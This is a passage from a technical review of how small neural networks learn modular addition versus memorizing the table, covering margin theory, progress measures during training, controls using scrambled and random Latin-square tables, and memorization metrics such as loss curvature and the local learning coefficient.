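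3. Write u, v and w as sums of waves. Over the whole table, products of waves with different frequencies average to zero. Each frequency then contributes the product of its three strengths, multiplied by a cosine that is largest when the phases add up correctly.
4. Divide a fixed amount of squared weight among the frequencies. If one frequency gets it all, call its three strengths 1, which makes their product 1. If n frequencies share it equally, each strength falls to 1/√n and each product to 1/(n√n), so the n products add up to only 1/√n. A neuron that uses four frequencies gets half the lead of a neuron that uses one.

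Morwani and colleagues then combine such neurons into a network that has the same lead on every cell. The smallest lead in that network equals the best possible average lead, so no network can have a larger margin.

Step 4 also puts storing a cell at a disadvantage, because a neuron that stores 5 + 4 has only one nonzero entry in each of its three lists, which spreads its weight equally over every frequency.

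### How much the stored table loses

Morwani and colleagues don't give a figure for the storage network's margin, but it follows from their formulas. The construction works best when a neuron's three nonzero weights are equal in size. If the neuron's length is n, each of these weights is n/√3, and the pair of neurons for a cell gives the right answer a score of 4n³ / (3√3). A network of 2p² such neurons has total size 1 when n³ = 1 / (2p²), so its margin is

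2 / (3√3 · p²)

Dividing the best margin by this one gives p√p / (√2 · (p − 1)), which is close to √(p/2):

| p | Best margin | Margin of the storage network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0171 | 0.0079 | 2.2 |
| 23 | 0.00258 | 0.00073 | 3.5 |
| 113 | 0.000229 | 0.000030 | 7.6 |
| 997 | 0.0000087 | 0.00000039 | 22 |

These ratios are calculated from the published formulas, and nobody measured them on trained networks. The ratio never falls below about 1.8, its value at p = 3. This comparison therefore never favours storage, though Varma and colleagues allowed that a small enough table might, even at full coverage.

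The size of the advantage depends on how one measures weights. Scores grow with the cube of the weights, so the storage network for p = 113 needs weights only about twice as large to match the lead of the network that adds. The gap is wider in the sum of squared weights, which ordinary weight decay pushes down. At the 2.4 per cell worked out earlier, that sum is about 30,000 for storing all 12,769 cells and about 2,050 for adding.

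A better-designed stored table might have a larger margin than two neurons per cell allow, but the theorem also implies that it can't reach the maximum if any of its neurons mixes frequencies. The theorem doesn't determine how close such a table could come.

Two results connect the margin to training. He and colleagues show that while the scores are still small, reducing the loss is the same as increasing the average lead, the quantity in step 1. Morwani and colleagues also rely on a theorem by Wei and colleagues (2019), who proved that as the penalty on weight size gets weaker, the networks with the lowest combined loss and penalty have margins that approach the maximum. The theorem covers only those networks, and training might stop at a worse one.

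Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 500 squaring neurons on addition modulo 71, with a penalty on the norm from the theorem, and it did not store the table. The margin climbed to nearly the predicted maximum, and nearly every neuron ended up with a single frequency. But storing that table with two neurons per cell takes 10,082 neurons, so the network was too small to store it that way. The network of He and colleagues is the better test because it has enough neurons to store its table.

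### How far the result reaches

**Other activations.** ReLU networks learn slightly less tidy waves. When Morwani and colleagues trained ReLU neurons with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the strongest frequency typically held about 90 percent of the power in a neuron's input weights. In experiments by He and colleagues, ReLU neurons that started on a single frequency had small amounts of its multiples after 30,000 steps. A neuron that started at frequency 1, for example, picked up a little of frequencies 3 and 5. Squaring neurons are tidier in theory but train badly, because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest.

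He and colleagues also replaced ReLU with other functions after training. The network still got every sum right with the absolute value, x², x⁴, x⁸ or an exponential, but with x or x³ its accuracy fell to about 4 percent, the level of guessing. This shows which part of ReLU the finished network depends on, but it isn't evidence against storage, because the storage network also gets every sum right with ReLU, the absolute value, x⁴ or an exponential.

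Neither He and colleagues nor Kunin and colleagues include weight decay in their equations, so waves can start forming on a full table without it. The margin argument is less secure without weight decay. Morwani and colleagues cite proofs that, once the loss is low enough in networks of this general type, the weights drift toward a state in which no small change would improve the margin. That state need not have the best margin, and the proofs don't rule out that training could end with a stored table.

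All the theory about how waves form assumes small starting weights. Kunin and colleagues note that with very large ones, training enters the kernel regime, where the neurons hardly change from their random starting patterns and the network fits the data through many tiny adjustments. Waves would not take over the neurons, so a network trained this way could plausibly fit the whole table without learning to add.

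**Narrow and wide networks.** The theorem doesn't cover networks with fewer than 4(p − 1) neurons. He and colleagues say that training can succeed with fewer, but a small group of neurons can't spread its phases evenly, and the voting is harder to see. Storing the table also gets harder as a network narrows, so wide networks are the more interesting case. Sager and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 31 with 2,048 neurons in its first hidden layer, more than the 1,922 needed to store the table at two neurons per cell. They held out 40 percent of the table, and the network got 99.8 percent of those sums right. This isn't a full-coverage result, but it shows that a network with enough room to store the table won't necessarily do so.

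**Other learning rules.** Standard training computes each weight's correction by passing the error back through the network's own weights. Sager and colleagues tried several alternatives, including feedback alignment, which passes the error back through fixed random weights, and sign-SGD, which keeps only the direction of each correction. With either rule, the networks fit the training sums, but their accuracy on the held-out sums stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs.

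Their explanation is that some changes to the weights leave every training answer the same. Weight decay normally removes this leftover weight, but a learning signal that isn't the true gradient of the loss can keep it in place. On their measure, the leftover weight averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for the learning rules that led to grokking and between 26 and 135 for those that only memorized. Within a single rule, though, the measure didn't predict which runs would generalize. The result does show that the preference for waves comes partly from the training method.

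### Has anyone found a network storing the full table?

None of these four studies reports a network that trained on every cell of an addition table and stored the cells separately. This is only weak evidence that such networks don't occur, because none of the studies set out to find one. He and colleagues wanted a network they could interpret, Morwani and colleagues were checking a theorem, Kunin and colleagues a predicted order, and Sager and colleagues always held out part of the table. Feedback alignment and very large starting weights are the obvious settings to try. A researcher could train on all the cells, then check whether small groups of neurons affect the scores across the whole table or in only a few cells.

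The ungrokking experiment of Varma and colleagues is indirect evidence that transformers learn a shared mechanism when they are trained on the whole table with ordinary training and weight decay. Some of their networks, after training on the whole table, kept about 70 percent accuracy when further training used only 800 to 1,000 cells. Weight decay should have eroded any stored entries that training no longer refreshed. Those subsets were too small for a network to do as well from scratch, so the mechanism that answered the other sums had most likely formed during training on the whole table.

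## Can the course of training reveal what the network is doing?

Researchers can save copies of a network's weights during training, called checkpoints, and take the same measurements on each one. Training accuracy is of little use because it reaches 100 percent early and stays there. Researchers instead look for a progress measure, a number computed from the network's internals that tracks a mechanism as it forms, before behaviour changes. Barak and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022, and Nanda and colleagues then built two such measures from the circle procedure they had found in their trained transformer.

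### Restricted and excluded loss

Both measures start with the same calculation. The researcher runs a checkpoint on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 and records the score it gives each candidate answer. The scores for any one candidate answer fill a 113 by 113 table, which is a weighted sum of 12,769 fixed patterns. Each pattern multiplies a wave in the first number by a wave in the second. Twenty of the patterns, four for each of the five key frequencies, use the same key frequency for both numbers.

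- For the restricted loss, the researcher keeps those twenty patterns and the constant one, sets all the others to zero, and computes the loss from the scores that remain.
- For the excluded loss, the researcher sets only the key frequencies to zero, keeps everything else, and computes the loss on the training sums.

If a network adds by the circle procedure, its answers depend on the key frequencies, so the restricted loss is low and the excluded loss is high. If a network has stored 3,800 training answers, its scores are spread over thousands of patterns, so its restricted loss is high. Its excluded loss stays low because deleting a few patterns does little damage.

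Both calculations need the network's scores on every pair, including the held-out ones. The excluded loss needs the right answers only for the training sums. Researchers can compute the restricted loss on either the training sums or the held-out sums. In the main run the two versions were almost identical, because scores rebuilt from so few waves cannot capture anything specific to the training sums.

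Both measures therefore still work when every cell is in the training data, though there is no longer a held-out loss whose sudden drop they could anticipate. Suppose the storage network's weights are large enough for the right answer's score to exceed the others by 20, which gives a loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, as in the trained transformer. By the formulas for its scores, its restricted loss would be about 3.1, not far below the 4.7 from guessing, and its excluded loss would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶. A network that adds would instead have a low restricted loss and a high excluded loss. But the storage network with copied scores would match the adding network on both measures, as it does on any test of the scores.

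### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues applied the two measures to their main run, in which each epoch was a single update. They divided the run into three stages:

| Stage | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls with the training loss | High | High | Rises |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat | Falls |
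| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly | Drops sharply |

During circuit formation, the network's answers on the training sums depended more and more on the five frequencies, although its loss on those sums hardly changed. The held-out loss dropped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed most of what the network had stored. So held-out accuracy jumped at the end of a change that had been under way for 8,000 epochs. Four more runs with different random starts went through the same stages. All four finished memorizing around epoch 1,400 but reached the later stages at different times. In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose.

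These stages may not exist when a network trains on most of the table. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 60 percent or more of the cells, the networks generalized without a delay and still learned the circle procedure. Such a run has no long plateau in which to look for hidden progress, and no clear period of pure memorization to compare to the finished network.

### How early does the structure appear?

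To study grokking, He and colleagues held out a quarter of their table modulo 23 in a separate run. Besides the usual losses and accuracies, they tracked three numbers, none of which needs a held-out set:

- how far each neuron's phases are from the rule that the output phase is twice the input phase;
- how concentrated each neuron's weights are on one frequency, on a scale that reaches 1 when a single Fourier coefficient holds all the strength;
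- the total size of the weights.

They also describe three stages, but with different boundaries. In the first stage, the network quickly reduces its training loss, and all the frequencies in a neuron grow, at different speeds. It first learns the training sums whose mirrors are also in training, while its accuracy on the other training sums falls to zero. It learns those last. Training accuracy peaks at about step 1,000. In the second stage, weight decay trims each neuron's weaker frequencies while the strongest one keeps growing, and the held-out loss drops sharply. In the third stage, from about step 10,000, weight decay is the main force, and held-out accuracy rises slowly toward 100 percent.

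As the held-out loss fell, the weights in this run kept growing, whereas the transformer's weights shrank. So not every network goes through the stages in the same way. In both runs, though, weight decay removed activity that wasn't part of the waves, and He and colleagues describe even the memorizing network as a disturbed version of the Fourier solution.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) tested how good that early version is. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons and trained on 30 percent of the addition table modulo 97. After training, most neurons had input weights close to a square wave, which switches between a high and a low value, and the phases of the two input waves added up to the phase of the output wave.

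Swaroop then rebuilt each network from its waves. For every neuron, the procedure reads off the strongest frequency and the three phases. It replaces the input weights with perfect square waves and the output weights with a perfect cosine, all of the same strength. Swaroop applied this to the finished networks and to checkpoints saved when training accuracy first reached 99 percent. Some networks also trained on data in which up to 30 percent of the answers were deliberately wrong. These are averages over 15 random starts:

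| Wrong answers in training | Checkpoint | Held-out accuracy of the network | Held-out accuracy after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% training accuracy | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| None | Final | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 99% training accuracy | 0.1% | 67.6% |
| 30% | Final | 0.4% | 95.8% |

A network that had only memorized, by the usual standard, already had most of the frequencies and phases needed for addition. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. This is compatible with the finding that the transformer didn't use its key frequencies during memorization, because a network can contain waves without relying on them. The excluded loss measures whether a network's answers depend on certain waves, while rebuilding measures whether a researcher could make an adding network out of them.

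Rebuilding also supplies part of the algorithm, because it gives every neuron a clean wave of equal strength. When Swaroop kept the strengths and biases (constant offsets) that the early checkpoints had learned, accuracy was only 37 to 63 percent. The same procedure applied to random weights gave an accuracy of about 1 in 97, the level of guessing, so the accuracy depends on what training put into the weights. But random weights have never been fitted to any data, so a network trained entirely on scrambled answers would be a better comparison. The noisy networks don't provide it, because at least 70 percent of their training answers were right.

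Failing to rebuild a network also proves little. Networks that used a different activation function, tanh, got 99.6 percent of the held-out sums right, but their rebuilt versions got about 1 percent. Their phases followed the usual rule apart from a possible shift of half a turn, which the rebuilding procedure doesn't allow for.

### Changes during a flat loss

A network can keep changing while its training loss stays flat, and an experimenter who trains on the whole table has no held-out accuracy to reveal the change. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan demonstrate this in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on 80 percent of the addition table modulo 31, and looked at updates 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had fixed before the runs. In every run, the network got all 768 training sums right throughout the window and its training loss varied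 by less than 8 percent, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7 and 98.4 percent.

This is possible because the loss also depends on confidence. The loss in the window was about 1.5, compared with 3.4 for guessing, so the networks gave correct answers with low confidence. Apart from weight decay, the training method also moves the weights by a fixed distance at each update, however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving while the loss stays level.

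To follow the neurons, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used a number they call the Fourier fraction:

1. Record each neuron's activity on all p² inputs and subtract its average.
2. Replace each value with the average over the p inputs that have the same sum a + b.
3. Add up the squares of the values from step 2 over all neurons, and divide by the same total for the values from step 1.

The result is the share of the neurons' variation that depends only on the sum a + b. It is 1 if every neuron's activity depends only on that sum. A neuron that responds to a single cell scores 1 / (p + 1), or about 0.03 for p = 31.

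In the 20 runs, the fraction rose from about 0.02 to between 0.115 and 0.116. That looks small, but even the network with the best possible margin, in the theorem of Morwani and colleagues, reaches only 2/5. Each of its neurons adds two waves of equal strength and squares the total. With A and B standing for the angles of the two numbers, the result is

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

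Subtracting the average removes the constant term, 1. The variation of a wave is proportional to the square of its height, so the other four terms contribute ¼, ¼, 1 and 1, a total of 2½. Only cos(A + B) depends on the sum, and it accounts for 1 / 2½ = 2/5 of the variation. The other waves cancel when the output weights combine many neurons.

The trained networks used ReLU instead of squaring. For a ReLU neuron that adds two clean waves of equal strength, the same kind of calculation gives a fraction of about 0.114. The runs ended almost exactly at that value, which is consistent with their neurons having become clean waves, though the fraction alone can't prove it.

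Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted new output weights to the neurons' activity at various points in training, using only the training sums, and tested them on the held-out sums. The refitted weights reached 90 percent accuracy at update 6,500 in every run, and the network's own output weights did so more than 3,000 updates later. The neurons' activity was therefore enough to get most of the held-out sums right before the network itself did. In the team's one-layer transformers, however, the refitted weights lagged behind the network unless the refit used only the eight strongest frequencies.

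The flat loss depends on the setup too. The researchers chose the settings in a search that used held-out accuracy, though on different runs. With the same design and stricter criteria, nine of ten runs succeeded at p = 23 and none at p = 47 or above, where some training sums stayed wrong. The transformers needed an extra output scale that shrank slowly during training. The results still show that a network can change greatly inside while its training loss stays flat.

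### Measures that need no knowledge of the task

All the measures so far involve waves in the sum, so researchers can use them only if they already know how a network might add. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) use measures that need only the right answer for each input. They split a network into its last layer of weights, the readout, and everything before it, the encoder. At each checkpoint, they measure how well the encoder separates inputs with different answers and how well the readout uses that separation.

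One measure is the critical dimension. The researchers project the encoder's activity onto a random set of directions and check whether flat boundaries can still separate the groups of inputs with different answers. The critical dimension is the smallest number of directions at which the groups can be separated at least half the time. A low value means the groups are far enough apart to remain separable after most of the information is lost. Another measure compares the network's accuracy with that of a newly fitted readout, much as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did.

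Chou and colleagues applied these measures to addition modulo 113, the table of shuffles of five objects, and a task that depends on three hidden positions in a list of 40. In each case the encoder improved slowly from early in training, while the readout fitted the training data faster. This contradicts an older account in which a network's features stay almost fixed until grokking begins. Using the measures, they also identified a false case of grokking in a published example on handwritten digits. An unusual training setup had made the encoder worse early on, and the late rise in accuracy was partly a recovery from that.

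These measures can reveal a mechanism that nobody has thought of, but they can't by themselves distinguish a stored table from an algorithm. Suppose a network's first layer has one neuron for each cell of the addition table, and its second layer has one neuron for each answer, which collects all the cells with that answer. All inputs with the same answer would then produce the same activity in the second layer, and the groups would be perfectly separated, even though the network only looks answers up. The fresh readout is also no use at full coverage, because there are no held-out sums on which to compare it with the network's own readout.

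### Does the measure assume the answer?

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This can create hindsight bias. If the strengths of 56 frequencies drifted at random and a researcher picked the five that ended up strongest, those five would appear to have been growing all along. By these measures, a network that was learning some other algorithm would also look like a memorizer throughout training.

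Nanda and colleagues answer the first complaint with a version that needs no knowledge of how the run ended. At each checkpoint, they compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and take the highest value. They report broadly similar curves. This version still assumes that the network adds with waves, so a flat curve would show only that the network doesn't rely on any single wave. They call for measures that don't depend on the task, and they cannot predict from their own measures when the jump will come.

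A researcher can reduce the risk further by choosing the measure and the time window on some runs and then testing them unchanged on new ones, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did. They also describe a control that repeats the Fourier-fraction calculation for a − b, a quantity that is useless for addition. But in the formula above, cos(A − B) is as strong as cos(A + B), so a perfect adding network would have the same fraction for both. The control makes more sense on the output scores, where the a − b waves should have cancelled.

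### Signals in networks that don't add

A strong Fourier signal can appear in a run that never generalizes. Tian and colleagues' mirrored runs developed a weak one, and Swaroop's noisy networks contained nearly everything needed for addition while getting only 0.4 percent of the held-out sums right. The signal can also be missing from a network that works. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, instead of weight decay. With half the neurons switched off, these networks got over 99.95 percent of the sums right. But their embeddings were much less concentrated on a few frequencies, scoring 0.20 to 0.26 on a measure of that concentration, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for one-layer networks trained with weight decay on the same table.

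The Fourier fraction can rise even when no new structure forms. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove this by constructing the starting weights of a network. One group of its neurons adds correctly from the start and keeps the same activity throughout training. A second group affects no answers, and a third makes the held-out answers wrong. As weight decay shrinks the last two groups, held-out accuracy goes from zero to 100 percent and the fraction rises by about 0.1, mainly because activity unrelated to the sum disappears.

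In all these cases, a wave in the weights is evidence about what a network contains, but a researcher has to test separately whether the network's answers depend on that wave. The excluded loss does this for the scores. A stronger test would delete a frequency from the neurons' activity at each checkpoint and count how many cells become wrong, which works equally well at full coverage. As a control, a researcher can also run the same measure on a network trained on a table of the same size with scrambled answers. If the signal rises there too, it isn't a sign of addition.

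### Can history identify the final mechanism?

The order of events in training shows how a mechanism formed but may not settle what the mechanism is. Varma and colleagues showed in a simulation that a grokking curve doesn't rule out pure storage. Smooth internal changes don't rule it out either, since a network could build up stored answers gradually.

A researcher could test how reliably training history reveals a network's mechanism by recording it for networks whose mechanisms are known. For example, the researcher could train one group of networks on the real table and another on scrambled answers, examine the weights to confirm which networks store their answers, and then see whether someone with only the training curves can tell the groups apart. None of these studies reports such a blind test.

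If researchers fully understood a network's final weights, its training history could add nothing about the mechanism, because two networks with identical weights do the same calculation on every input, however they got those weights. But accounts of the weights are rarely complete. In the main transformer, the formula for a single frequency fits 79 of the 512 neurons poorly. The finished network's loss was also still lower on its training sums than on the held-out ones, so cleanup had probably left some memorized answers in the weights. A training record can help a researcher find such remnants.

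The training record can also be used to check the measurements. The checkpoint at epoch 1,400 has the same architecture as the one at epoch 14,000 but gets only its training sums right. A measure that gives the same result for both can't distinguish a stored table from an algorithm. When the whole table is in training, there may be no such checkpoint, and the comparison has to come from a different network, trained on a table that can only be stored.

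## What does memorizing look like when the table has no rule?

If a table has no rule, a network can only store it, so a measure meant to detect algorithms should not detect one. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind on 97 × 97 tables in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*.

They made ten of their tables from addition modulo 97 by shuffling the rows and columns and renaming the answers, all at random, which they call relabelling. Eight others were random Latin squares, which they built by placing one answer at a time in 97 free cells, no two in the same row or column. In both kinds of table, every answer appears once in each row and column.

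They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on a random 30 percent of each table, or 2,823 cells, from three random starts:

| | Scrambled addition | Random Latin squares |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 10 | 8 |
| Runs | 30 | 24 |
| Fitted the training cells | All runs | All runs |
| Median held-out accuracy | 100% | 0.05% |
| Range of held-out accuracy | 96.9% to 100% | 0% to 0.14% |

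Random guessing would get about 68 of the 6,586 held-out cells right, but the median run on a random Latin square got three. Accuracy can fall below chance because any answer that already appears in a cell's row or column is wrong for that cell, and the networks apparently favored those answers. If a network stores 5 + 4 = 2 imprecisely, for example, it may also raise the score of 2 in other cells of row 5, where 2 can't be right.

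On scrambled addition, held-out accuracy jumped between updates 13,000 and 21,000. About 93 percent of the variation in timing came from the random start and 7 percent from the scrambling.

### Why scrambled addition looks like noise

For a prime p, any p by p table has a formula, a polynomial in the two numbers x and y. For addition it is x + y, which has two terms. Suppose somebody swaps just two answers in the table modulo 7, writing 0 wherever the sum is 1 and 1 wherever it is 0. With s standing for x + y, the formula becomes

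s⁵ + s⁴ + s³ + s² + 2s + 1

For s = 1 this gives 7, which is 0 modulo 7. For s = 2 it gives 65, which is 2, as before. The formula has 21 terms when multiplied out in x and y. After a full scrambling modulo 97, Gu and colleagues' formulas had between 9,108 and 9,134 of the 9,409 possible terms. The random squares had between 9,107 and 9,127, so you can't tell a scrambled rule from no rule by counting the formula's terms.

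A network receives each number as an unrelated symbol. If somebody swaps rows 5 and 6 of an addition table, swapping the row embeddings of 5 and 6 makes a network that adds correctly fit the new table. Every network for addition therefore has a counterpart for any table made by shuffling the rows, with the same scores and the same total weight size.

This makes scrambled addition a useful control for the opposite error, mistaking an algorithm for a stored table. In a network that has learned it by the circle procedure, the waves follow the numbers' original order, which the scrambling hides. A Fourier measure applied to the scrambled order would show noise, as if the network had stored the table. A measure that assumes nothing about the algorithm should give the same result for addition and scrambled addition, and a different one for a random square.

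### Two theorems about large tables

Gu and colleagues also proved two results about what happens as tables grow, with a random split and a fixed training fraction.

The positive result covers the table of any finite commutative group. This is a set with an operation that behaves like addition: order and grouping don't matter, one element changes nothing (as 0 does), and every element has an opposite that undoes it. The theorem has three further conditions:

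- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, a separate embedding for each of the two numbers, and as many neurons as the table has cells.
- It gets every training cell right by a lead of at least 1.
- Its sum of squared weights is the smallest possible for a network that does this.

Several networks may tie for smallest, and they may disagree on the held-out cells. According to the theorem, as the table grows, even the worst of them has an accuracy on the held-out cells that approaches 100 percent, with probability approaching 1. This holds for any fixed training fraction, however small.

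The proof starts with a small network that computes the whole table with the circle procedure, using a number of frequencies that grows with the logarithm of p. The smallest network can be no larger than this one. Gu and colleagues then count the ways a network that small could be clearly wrong on a sizeable part of the table. There are so few that a random training set almost certainly includes an error from each.

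The theorem covers the smallest networks, but training may stop at a larger one. It also gives no minimum table size. In a separate experiment on addition, the smallest training fraction at which all five runs reached 100 percent fell from 33 percent at p = 47 to 20 percent at p = 211. The theorem doesn't cover tables of non-commutative groups, such as the one for shuffles. When Gu and colleagues trained networks on another non-commutative group, the 64 symmetries of a 32-sided polygon, held-out accuracy rose late in all six runs, to a median of 87 percent.

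The negative result applies to a Latin square drawn at random from all those of its size. As the size grows, the probability that a method seeing only the training cells gets at least any fixed share of the held-out cells right shrinks to zero. This holds for every method, not just neural networks, because many squares fit the same training answers. There are more than 10^10,500 Latin squares of order 97, but 2,823 training cells can be filled in fewer than 10^5,610 ways. A set of training answers therefore fits more than 10^4,800 squares on average, and nothing in the training data indicates which one is right.

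Even at order 97, with 30 percent of the table in training, the published bound rules out only accuracies above about 84 percent. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the random squares in the experiment, because the construction that produced them doesn't make all Latin squares equally likely. The near-zero accuracy on those squares is therefore evidence separate from the theorem.

### Tables with some wrong answers

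Some tables have a rule for one part of the answer and none for the other. In one of Gu and colleagues' tables, each of 64 symbols stands for a bit (0 or 1) and one of 32 values. The bits add modulo 2, while a random square determines how the values combine. Networks trained on 30 percent of this table learned the part with a rule. They got the whole answer right on a median of 0.3 percent of the held-out cells, but the bit right on 98 percent.

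Researchers have studied addition tables with some wrong answers, another mixture, for longer. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network of 500 squaring neurons on half of the addition table modulo 97. They first replaced the answers in 35 percent of the training cells with random ones. Addition can't produce those answers, so a network that gives them must have stored them.

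Without weight decay, the network fit nearly all its training cells, including those with wrong answers, and still got nearly all the held-out sums right, so it had learned the rule and also stored the exceptions.

To find out which neurons did which job, Doshi and colleagues measured how widely each neuron's weights spread over the frequencies. They used the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of the fourth powers of the Fourier components' strengths divided by the square of the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1 if one component has all the strength and 1/n if n components share it equally. A neuron that stores a single cell uses every frequency equally, so its ratio is 1/97, or about 0.01.

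The trained network's neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios. Doshi and colleagues then deleted neurons one at a time. When they started from the lowest ratio, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong answers in its training data, while accuracy on the held-out sums and the correct training sums stayed high. When they started from the highest, accuracy on the held-out sums fell, but the network still reproduced the wrong answers.

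With moderate weight decay, the network stored only some of the wrong answers. With stronger weight decay, it stored none and gave the true sum on those cells, which the researchers call inversion. With still stronger weight decay, it first learned to add, then lost everything it had learned as its weights shrank toward zero.

Later work shows that the rule and the stored answers aren't always in separate neurons. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained ReLU networks on half of the table modulo 113, with up to 80 percent of the training answers wrong, which left only about 1,280 of roughly 6,400 training cells correct. The networks did poorly on held-out sums. Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and the same frequency in its input weights. The filtered networks got nearly all the held-out sums right, while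 the discarded remainder still fit many of the wrong answers. Deleting whole neurons helped much less, so the same neurons must carry both the rule and the stored answers.

A filter can also supply the rule itself. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes a pure lookup table that stores the answers for 3,830 training cells of the addition table modulo 113 and returns zeros for everything else. On the 8,939 held-out cells, it does no better than guessing. When its scores are averaged over all the cells with the same sum, it gets every held-out cell right in all five random splits. The averaging groups cells by their correct answer, so it copies the answer stored for about 34 of each sum's 113 cells to the other 79.

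Liu and Lu's filter doesn't average over sums, so averaging couldn't make a lookup table pass it. But it assumes that the useful part of each neuron is a single wave. Running it on a network trained entirely on random answers would show how much the filter itself adds.

A researcher could also train a network on every cell of an addition table with a few percent of the answers wrong, then delete the neurons with low ratios. If the network then gives the true sums on the altered cells, it can't have stored those answers, because it never trained on them. Both a + b and b + a would need wrong answers, or the network could get the sum from the other order.

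### Measures that don't look for waves

The inverse participation ratio works only if the algorithm uses waves that follow the order in which the numbers are written. Liu and Lu found it less suitable for modular multiplication, which is addition with the numbers renamed. They suggest scoring each neuron by the largest contribution it could make to any answer, which needs no assumption about frequencies. This score worked about as well as the ratio on addition and better on multiplication.

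Agreement between networks is another measure that assumes nothing about the algorithm. According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that have memorized the same random labels agree on the training images but differ substantially on new ones. When the training set contains the whole table, there are no new cells on which to compare the networks, but three other measures don't need new cells.

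**Loss curvature** is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) averages it over many examples. Each memorized example has a different sharp direction, so each of these directions looks nearly flat on average. For example, in a 7 by 7 table, a weight change that raises the loss by 0.49 on one cell and nowhere else raises the average loss by only 0.01. Directions that many examples share stay moderately curved.

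Merullo and colleagues trained an image model with 86 million weights on about a million photographs, 10 percent of which had random labels. At the model's last layer, the most curved tenth of the directions responded more than twice as strongly to ordinary images as to those with random labels. In one layer of the language model OLMo-2 7B, the corresponding directions responded 26 percent more strongly to ordinary text than to memorized passages. The flattest half responded 23 percent more strongly to the memorized passages. When the researchers removed the flat directions, the model recited much less of its training text.

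Removing those directions also made the language model worse at arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on directions few inputs use, whether or not the model has memorized the particular sums. An algorithm that few inputs need can therefore look like memorization on this measure. That shouldn't be a problem in a network trained only on addition, because every input uses the adding mechanism. The random-label test is a control with no rule to learn, but it uses photographs rather than small tables.

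**The local learning coefficient** comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can give the same behaviour. Around the trained weights is a region of settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. If a network has one weight w and its loss is w², cutting ε to a quarter halves the range of allowed weights, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range shrinks by only 29 percent and λ = 1/4. A weight that affects nothing adds zero to λ. For the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, λ can be at most 113,024, half the number of weights, and it reaches this limit only if every weight matters independently.

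A network that stores thousands of unrelated answers should need more independent settings than one that adds, so its learning coefficient should be higher. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this idea to grokking. When two solutions fit the training data about equally well, the theory favours the one with the lower coefficient. An earlier hackathon project, *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, estimated the coefficient at successive checkpoints of a one-layer network. Its author couldn't tell from the estimates when the network began to generalize, and thought the coefficient's rise might only reflect the falling training loss. Both projects followed networks that eventually generalized. Comparing a network fully trained on an addition table with one fully trained on a random table would test the measure more directly.

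**The tangent kernel** measures how much a network's outputs on two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way. For each weight, a researcher calculates how much a small change would move the output on each input, multiplies the two numbers, and adds up the products over all the weights. Doing this for every pair of inputs gives a grid, and standard algebra extracts its strongest patterns, each of which assigns one number to every input.

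In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) computed these patterns for a network with 512 squaring neurons, trained on 70 percent of the addition table modulo 29. The 56 strongest patterns matched waves in the first number with a score of 27.54 out of 28. The next 56 matched waves in the sum with a score of 26.53, compared with about 1.8 for random patterns. In a transformer with two key frequencies, the strongest patterns matched waves at those frequencies with scores of about 3.9 out of 4.

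The score of 27.54 shows only that the strongest patterns depend on one input number at a time, because waves at all 14 frequencies can match any pattern in one number. Lin found this alignment before training started. The match with the sum is more informative, since it was small at the start and rose fastest around the onset of grokking. Lin used random patterns as the control, but networks trained on a table with no rule would be a harder test because their kernels also have structure.

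### Train the same network on both tables in full

A direct control for full coverage is to train one network design on every cell of a structured table, and again on every cell of a table with no rule. Four tables of the same size would be useful:

1. Addition modulo 97.
2. Scrambled addition, to check that a measure doesn't depend on the order of the numbers.
3. A random Latin square, which keeps the rule about rows and columns but nothing else.
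4. A table of independent random answers, with no rule at all.

The network needs enough room to store the table. Otherwise, the comparison can't show whether it learns a rule when it could have memorized the answers. The design that Gu and colleagues trained has about 140,000 weights. A complete 97-by-97 random table holds about 62,000 bits, or 0.44 bits per weight, which is below the lowest storage rate quoted earlier. The network must also treat a + b and b + a as different inputs. Otherwise, as Liu and Lu point out, it can't fit random answers that differ between the two, whatever its size.

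The researcher would train each network until it got every cell right, from perhaps ten random starts, and then compare three things.

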